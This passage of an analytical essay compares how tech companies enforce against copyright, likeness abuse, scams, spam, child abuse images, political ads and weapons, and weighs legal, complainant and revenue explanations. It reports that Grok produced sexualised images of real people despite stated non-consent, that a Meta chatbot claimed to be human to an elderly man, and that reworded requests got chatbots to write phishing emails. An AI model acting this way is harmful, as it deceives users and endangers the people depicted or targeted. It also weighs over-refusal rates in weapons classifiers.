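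Newer models have replaced all four, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But all four were given the same task, so the range shows that a company's choices matter. It also means that strong copyright enforcement in generative AI is more common for short, famous and easily requested works, such as songs, than for copyrighted works in general.

### Famous faces and private ones

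From the start, Sora had stricter rules for faces than for characters. To appear in other people's videos, a person had to record a short video of themselves. They could then choose who used their likeness and withdraw permission later. As with YouTube's likeness detection, the recording gave OpenAI a reference file.

These rules nominally protected everyone, but when the rules failed, famous people had unions and agencies to negotiate for them, which private people lack. After Sora generated the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his permission, he went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and two large talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Days earlier it had stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos.

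People whose photographs were edited by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had even less protection. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or less clothing. Grok posted the pictures publicly in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate didn't separate out pictures whose subjects had consented.

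Regulators got partial results within weeks. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested the new rules by submitting photos of themselves and colleagues and telling Grok that the subjects hadn't consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 requests and 29 of 43 in a later round.

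Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests, so technical difficulty doesn't explain Grok's answers. However, Ding and colleagues cite a *Wired* investigation that found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis. The law was also weak at the time. The Take It Down Act's removal duty didn't begin until May 2026, and it concerns published images rather than a developer's safeguards. Several state laws criminalize creating such images but don't make clear whether the creator is the user, the chatbot company or the model's developer.

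Safeguards on commercial chatbots don't constrain people who run their own image models. *It Takes a Forum* found 156 add-on files circulating on the message board 4chan that adapt such models to depict particular people, including 141 female celebrities. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures. Fame gives these women little protection, because an anonymous forum has no licence to revoke or company to sue. The companies that host such files are easier to influence. Civitai, a large library of image models, now has a policy against sexual or other misuse of real people's likenesses, which the study cites as evidence that hosts can act effectively.

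### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's internal standards for its chatbots show which harms its staff thought needed specific rules. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document of more than 200 pages, which Reuters described in August 2025. The document instructed staff to reject requests for a naked picture of the singer Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a picture of her topless but covering herself, it suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead.

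The same standards allowed a chatbot to tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. The document called this "obviously incorrect" but said no policy required information to be accurate. The standards did prohibit definitive medical advice, such as a statement beginning "I recommend". Meta's staff had already identified the falsehood in this example, although guaranteeing accuracy in general would be difficult.

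The difference may be explained by how much power the harmed person has to complain, because Swift could sue Meta or turn her fans against it, while a patient might never discover why a treatment had failed. But the comparison is limited, because sexual images and false medical claims are different harms, and using Swift as an example of how to treat public figures doesn't prove that Meta left private people unprotected. Fame also didn't guarantee protection, since the standards allowed a false article about a British royal's sexual health if it carried a disclaimer.

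The standards also did not stop chatbots from claiming to be human. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. Although a notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, the chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there in March 2025 and died.

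A chatbot that claims to be human comes close to impersonation. Meta could have prevented this without a reference file, because it knew that every chatbot was software and could have told them all never to claim to be human. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's wish to increase the time people spent with its chatbots, and that Mark Zuckerberg had criticised managers for being too cautious. This supports the revenue explanation more than the technical one.

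### Cloned voices and scam emails

A voice-cloning company can also make a fairly simple check by asking the person whose voice it is to record a statement of consent. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in early 2025. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, relied on users to confirm that they had the right to clone a voice. Descript and Resemble AI had added technical checks, though the testers could get round some of them. The other four companies could therefore have done more, though this would have made their products less convenient.

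Scam emails are harder to block. For an investigation published in September 2025, Reuters and Harvard researcher Fred Heiding asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots sometimes refused, but simple changes to the request often got around the refusals. The team sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link.

The test didn't compare these emails with human ones, so it can't show how much the chatbots would help a fraudster. An earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues made that comparison with 101 participants. About 54% clicked on links in personalised emails written by AI, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. This suggests that AI lets anyone write scam emails as persuasive as an expert's.

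Developers can reply that scam emails look like ordinary ones, since an appeal for a fake charity can use the same words as one for a real charity. If few people requesting such emails were fraudsters, a filter would mostly turn away honest users, as with scam ads.

This is a good argument for allowing requests that reveal no bad purpose, but a weaker one when the user has asked for a phishing email or described the intended victims, as in some of the Reuters tests. Developers can also look beyond a single message, because a request that looks innocent alone may look different when the same account has made it in 20 languages under 20 names. OpenAI has closed accounts that it linked to organised scam operations. It also says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to carry them out.

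Requests for lyrics can also be innocent. The user may be a teacher who wants to discuss a song, or the songwriter who owns it. Most lyrics are available on licensed websites, so refusing to repeat them does little to limit access, just as refusing to write a scam email may not stop a capable fraudster. Developers accept more mistaken refusals over lyrics because wrongly providing them could cost developers much more than wrongly writing a scam email.

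### Benchmarks that cover several harms

A fair test would score the same models on copyright, fraud and impersonation. Existing benchmarks come close but don't allow a clear comparison. *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, contains 510 harmful tasks, 100 of which ask for copyrighted text. It scores those 100 by comparing the answer with the original text, and the rest with a classifier. A model can therefore pass the copyright test without refusing, because it doesn't remember the text, whereas writing a scam doesn't depend on remembering any particular text.

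AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, rates models on 12 kinds of hazard. It has a separate category for intellectual property but groups fraud with other non-violent crimes. A model could therefore score higher on intellectual property than on non-violent crime without being worse at refusing fraud than at refusing copyright infringement.

A better test would use requests whose harmful purpose is equally obvious, and only songs the model can reproduce. It would also count refusals of innocent requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for a gap between copyright and fraud in generative AI comes mainly from separate studies with different methods.

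### Lawsuits over self-harm

Individual victims can gain leverage over a company when the harm is serious enough. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. She alleged that a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character had contributed to his death. The company announced new protections for minors the day after she sued.

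In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Regulators and the press were also putting pressure on the company, so the lawsuits were not the only reason it acted.

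OpenAI made similar changes after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025, and it introduced parental controls the following month. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. The parents contrasted this with ChatGPT's refusal to provide copyrighted song lyrics and film scripts. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

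If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI could detect the danger but hadn't decided to stop the conversation. Stopping it might have been wrong, because a person in crisis may need the chatbot to keep talking and direct them to help. But parental controls and alerts don't require ending the conversation, and OpenAI introduced them soon after the suit.

These families had chat records that identified the company and showed what its product had written, and a claim large enough for lawyers to pursue, although they had no catalogue to license and no trade association. Someone who loses $300 to a scam email usually has no such records and too small a claim to interest a lawyer.

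## Spam, child abuse images, political advertising and weapons

Email providers filter spam well, although its recipients usually lose less than the victim of a $300 scam and have no trade association either. The liability and complainant-power explanations don't easily account for this. Child abuse images, political ads, terrorist videos and biological weapons also seem to conflict with at least one of the explanations. These cases were chosen because they are hard to explain, so the reasons they fit or don't fit matter more than the number that fit.

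### Spam

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, and more than 99.9% of all spam, phishing attempts and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. The percentage is probably too high, because it implies that each user sees only about two spam emails a year. If 10 million a minute were 99.9% of the total, about 14 million would get through each day, and Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users in 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

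Google also said in 2024 that a new language model was helping Gmail block 20% more spam, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024). If the total amount of spam had stayed the same, Gmail could have blocked at most 83% of it before. That conflicts with the 99.9% figure, so either spam had grown or the figure leaves out much of what Gmail misses. Still, Gmail stops billions of messages a day, which is far more filtering than the law requires.

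The main US law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, puts duties on senders. Recipients can't sue under it, and email providers aren't liable for delivering spam. The best-known lawsuit over Gmail's filter came from a sender, the Republican National Committee, which sued Google in 2022 because Gmail had put its fundraising emails in spam folders. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly under Section 230. Lawsuits like this push providers to filter less.

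Spam also counts against the technical explanation, because spammers keep changing their material. Google says in a security white paper for business customers that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day. A system that only looked for copies of the previous day's documents would miss most of them.

But spam is easier to detect than a scam ad in other ways. Spammers send the same message to many people, some of whom report it within minutes, so the classifier gets labels quickly. Mistakes also do less harm, because the provider can move a message to a spam folder instead of deleting it. In the threshold formula, m is zero because spammers pay Gmail nothing. Suppose H, the annoyance of one spam email, is 1, and the provider loses 10 in goodwill when it deletes a genuine message. It should then delete only messages that are at least 91% likely to be spam. If it loses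 only 1 when it moves a genuine message to the spam folder, it can move any message that is more than 50% likely to be spam.

Google also makes bulk senders prove that their emails come from the domain they name. According to Leave Me Alone, which sells a tool for cleaning up inboxes, Google tells them to keep spam complaints below 0.1% of messages and never let them reach 0.3%, which is 30 complaints per 10,000 messages.

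Meta has been more tolerant of paying customers. In 2025 one of its employees began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five of the accounts named in one report and found that two were still active more than six months later.

Much of this difference is probably due to how filtering affects the product's value to users. TechRadar described built-in security as one of Gmail's biggest draws, and Google uses its filtering to sell office software to businesses. Everybody with an email account sees spam, so a bad filter annoys every customer, whereas most people who see a scam ad don't lose money to it. Email users can also switch services more easily, because someone who moves from Gmail to Outlook can still write to the same people, while someone who leaves Facebook can no longer contact its other users there.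 That may be why Meta ignored most valid reports of scam messages even though it earned no advertising fee from them.

Spam therefore fits a broader version of the revenue explanation, in which companies work hard to stop a harm when it spoils the product they sell. This is an inference from how the products work. No experiment has varied the quality of a spam filter and measured how many customers left.

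### Child abuse images

In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which recognises copies of known child abuse images by hash matching. Microsoft gave it away, and Facebook adopted it in 2011 and Twitter in 2013. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child abuse online, maintains a list of hashes. Its analysts review each file at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

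US law requires companies to report the child abuse images they find but not to look for them. Techdirt's *Our Online Child Abuse Reporting System Is Overwhelmed* explains that forcing them to search would be unconstitutional, because a company searching on the government's orders would count as a government agent, and the Constitution restricts government searches. Knowingly failing to report is a crime, and since 2024 the largest companies have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first offence. Section 230 does not protect companies from federal criminal charges.

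By itself, a duty to report gives companies a reason not to search, since a company that never searches has little to report. The law therefore can't fully explain why so many large platforms scan their users' uploads.

The duty does affect what companies report. In 2024 Congress extended it to online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes, and to child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of enticement rose 158% and reports of trafficking rose 323%. NCMEC links both increases to the new law. This supports the liability explanation, although companies may have reported more of what they already knew about rather than detecting more. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that the number of reports doesn't measure how common the crimes are.

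Companies differ widely in how hard they look for child abuse images, and public condemnation doesn't explain the difference. Almost everyone condemns these images, which helps explain why no large platform defends leaving known ones online. But of the more than 2,000 companies registered to send reports to NCMEC, only just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75% of the reports. Size accounts for part of this gap. But Apple sent 267 reports in 2023 while Meta sent more than 30 million, although both faced the same law and the same public disgust. Apple had announced a plan in 2021 to check photos that users stored in its cloud service, then dropped it after privacy advocates objected.

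Concern for reputation can also discourage enforcement. Techdirt points out that politicians and journalists treat a large number of reports as a sign that a platform is failing, so a company that searches thoroughly can look worse than one that doesn't search. But scanning costs little when the software is free, and a mainstream platform earns no income from these images that it would want to keep.

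Matching works well against child abuse images because people share the same files repeatedly. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC over 20 years. Just under half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique, as were 28% of the 26.3 million videos. The share of new material may be higher in circulation than in these reports, because systems that look for known files report many of them.

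Detecting new images requires a classifier, which makes different mistakes. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had flagged a father who photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

Companies also report too much. AI-related reports to NCMEC rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI business sent 1.1 million of those, about possible abuse images in AI training data, and according to NCMEC they contained nothing that police could act on. Techdirt had earlier described the incentive to over-report, which is that a company risks prosecution if it reports too little and faces no penalty if it reports too much. Over-reporting makes extra work for the people who sort the reports. Amazon's reports improved in early 2026.

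Removal isn't always fast even for this material. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the images and videos took an average of 2.6 days to come down. That is longer than the 48 hours the Take It Down Act now allows and much longer than X took to act on copyright notices in 2024, though NCMEC's notices go to many hosts.

### Political ads and terrorist videos

Meta began checking the identities of political advertisers in 2018, six years before its staff objected to the cost of checking all advertisers. In September 2017 the company, then called Facebook, had disclosed that a Russian organisation bought about 3,000 ads around the 2016 US election. Senators responded with a bill to regulate online political advertising. Congress never passed it, but Facebook started asking buyers of political ads in the United States for a government ID and confirming their address with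 a code sent by post.

The threat of a law was therefore enough to make Facebook check identities, and the checks put little revenue at risk. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2019 that ads from politicians would bring in less than 0.5% of the company's revenue the following year. Political advertisers are also far fewer than advertisers overall, so checking them took fewer staff than checking everyone would have. Still, by 2018 Facebook knew how to verify an advertiser and was willing to turn away one who refused.

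Facebook's checks on political ads had large gaps. In October 2018 VICE News applied to run ads labelled as paid for by each of the 100 US senators, and Facebook approved all of them. It had checked who was buying the ads but not whether the name on the label was true. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) examined ads whose buyers hadn't declared them as political. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more political ads than it detected, and 55% of the ads it flagged in the United States weren't political. In some countries it missed ads from clearly political advertisers up to 53 times as often as in the United States. This may be partly because political pressure on the company was strongest in the United States, and its software may also have worked better in English.

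When the European Union introduced detailed rules on political advertising in October 2025, Meta stopped selling political ads there. These ads were a small part of its business, and giving them up cost less than complying with the rules, as with Craigslist and its personal ads.

Terrorist videos brought platforms little income and a lot of political trouble. After attacks in Paris and Brussels, European governments pressed technology companies to act, and in December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share hashes of terrorist images and videos. The shared database helps the companies detect this material, but each company decides for itself what to do with a match.

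Lawsuits played a smaller part. Families of people killed in attacks sued platforms in the United States, but an appeals court rejected one such case under Section 230 in 2019. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Twitter in another case because the family hadn't shown that the company knowingly helped the attackers. The EU's law requiring platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order took effect only in 2022. Governments were the powerful complainants here, and they could threaten to pass new laws.

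When a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the database had no copy of the video to match. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 were posted before they were removed. It then shared hashes of more than 800 edited versions with other companies.

### Biological and chemical weapons

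AI developers block requests that could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon, although no victim of such a weapon has sued them and the safeguards turn away paying customers. Detection is also hard, because a request about growing a pathogen could come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

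Anthropic uses classifiers that monitor both the request and the answer. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange using signals inside the model, and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the system increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to computation and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

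That rate is an average, so some users could be refused far more often. If 1% of harmless queries were about biology and all the mistakes fell on those, biologists would see one refusal in 20. The rate also comes from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic was much stricter when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85%, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

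OpenAI runs a similar system, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It trains the model to refuse, then uses a fast classifier to find conversations about biology or chemistry and a second model to judge whether to block the answer. It can also ban accounts. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
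|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 1% | 4.7% |

OpenAI therefore accepted almost five times as many wrong refusals on this test in return for stopping half of the harmful requests that the earlier model had let through. Other developers have gone further. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests.

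Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon also combine training, checks while the model answers, account enforcement and special access for trusted users (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

All three companies link these safeguards to their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In 2025 OpenAI applied its biology safeguards to GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic says it blocks so much with Fable 5 because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It judged that the same model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

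Newer laws didn't create these safeguards, though the companies may have hoped to influence or avoid regulation. A California law passed in September 2025 makes large developers publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. Anthropic published its policy in 2023 and put classifiers of this kind into a product in May 2025, before either set of duties applied.

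These facts seem to show that companies sometimes enforce rules even when liability, complainants or revenue don't push them to. Many people at these companies sincerely fear that AI could help cause a catastrophe, and several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. A policy adopted years before the danger was clear is easier to explain by conviction than by profit.

Defenders of the incentive account can reply that a catastrophe would be extremely expensive for the company too. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a developer $20 in lost business, and each malicious request it answers has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost it $10 billion. H is then $10,000, and the developer should block any request with more than a 0.2% chance of being malicious, even though 499 out of 500 requests at that score are harmless. Anthropic describes a similar "safety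 margin", in which it deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless.

A safeguard failure can also have serious political consequences. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had reported a failure in its safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it took the model offline for everyone. Access returned 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same things, but it still trained a stricter classifier, which flagged more harmless requests. The episode can't explain the biology safeguards, which were already in place.

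The lost revenue may be small, too. A customer whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer and usually keeps the subscription. Anthropic and OpenAI can also recover some of the business they turn away through the programmes they have set up to give vetted biologists fuller access. However, Anthropic sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world, which suggests that a long restriction would become expensive.

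The incentive account can fit this case, but partly because nobody can observe H, so anyone can explain a strict safeguard after the fact by assuming that the company feared a large enough loss. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, while a pandemic could do far more damage than that. Conviction probably explains some of the effort that goes beyond the company's own exposure, but it seems to be selective. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets danger levels for misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but has no separate level for fraud, which harms people every day.

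Weapons classifiers also weaken the excuse that technical limits prevent better enforcement against fraud. Like fraud, the harm they target depends on the user's intentions and can't be detected by matching content to an original. They work because the developers accept many false positives. Meta could not copy Fable 5's first approach exactly, since blocking almost every new advertiser would cost it much more than diverting biology questions cost Anthropic. But it could accept more false positives than a 95% threshold allows.

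### The cases compared

| Case | Who could sue or punish | Who complained | What enforcement cost or earned | Detection | What companies built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright on YouTube | Owners, with statutory damages | Studios and labels | Shared ad income and licences | Easy to match, hard to judge fair use | Content ID |
| Song lyrics in Claude | Music publishers | The same publishers | Few lost customers | Easy for exact lyrics | Filters under a court-enforced agreement |
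| Scam ads on Meta in the US | Few victims, because of Section 230 | Scattered users, some regulators | Lost ad income | Hard, but identity checks help | Bans at 95% certainty, surcharges, partial verification |
| Scam ads on Meta in Taiwan | A regulator, with a fine for each ad | Police, officials and the public | Lost ad income, but avoided larger fines | The same | Verification of all advertisers |
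| Impersonation of famous people | The person or brand, for some claims | Celebrities, agencies and brands | Some lost ad income | Easier with a reference face | Face matching |
| Impersonation of private people | Rarely anyone | The person and their friends | Mostly the cost of reviewing reports | Hard without a reference | Report forms, often ignored |
| Intimate images of adults | The FTC, since May 2026 | The person shown | Little income at stake | Easy for copies, but consent is invisible | Hash matching and 48-hour removal |
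| Card fraud | Customers entitled to refunds | Cardholders and merchants | Saved refunds | Helped by spending histories | Scoring of each payment |
| APP fraud in Britain | Victims entitled to refunds, since October 2024 | Victims and Which? | Saved refunds, but more spent on checks | Hard, because the real customer pays | Payment holds and checks on receiving accounts |
| Phishing sites, 2007–08 | Rarely anyone | Banks and their contractors | Almost nothing for most hosts | Easy once reported | Removal on request |
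| Spam | Almost nobody | Scattered users | A better product | New each day, but quickly reported | Filters and rules for bulk senders |
| Child abuse images | Prosecutors, for failing to report | NCMEC, police and the public | Little cost for known images | Easy for known images, hard for new ones | PhotoDNA and shared hashes |
| Political ads | Nobody under federal law in 2018 | Congress and the press | Under 0.5% of revenue at stake | Identity easy, political content harder | Identity checks and labels |
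| Terrorist videos | Victims' families sued and lost | Governments | Little income at stake | Easy for known videos | A shared hash database |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Governments, increasingly | Staff, experts and officials | About 1% more computing, some lost users | Hard, because research looks similar | Classifiers, bans and vetted access |
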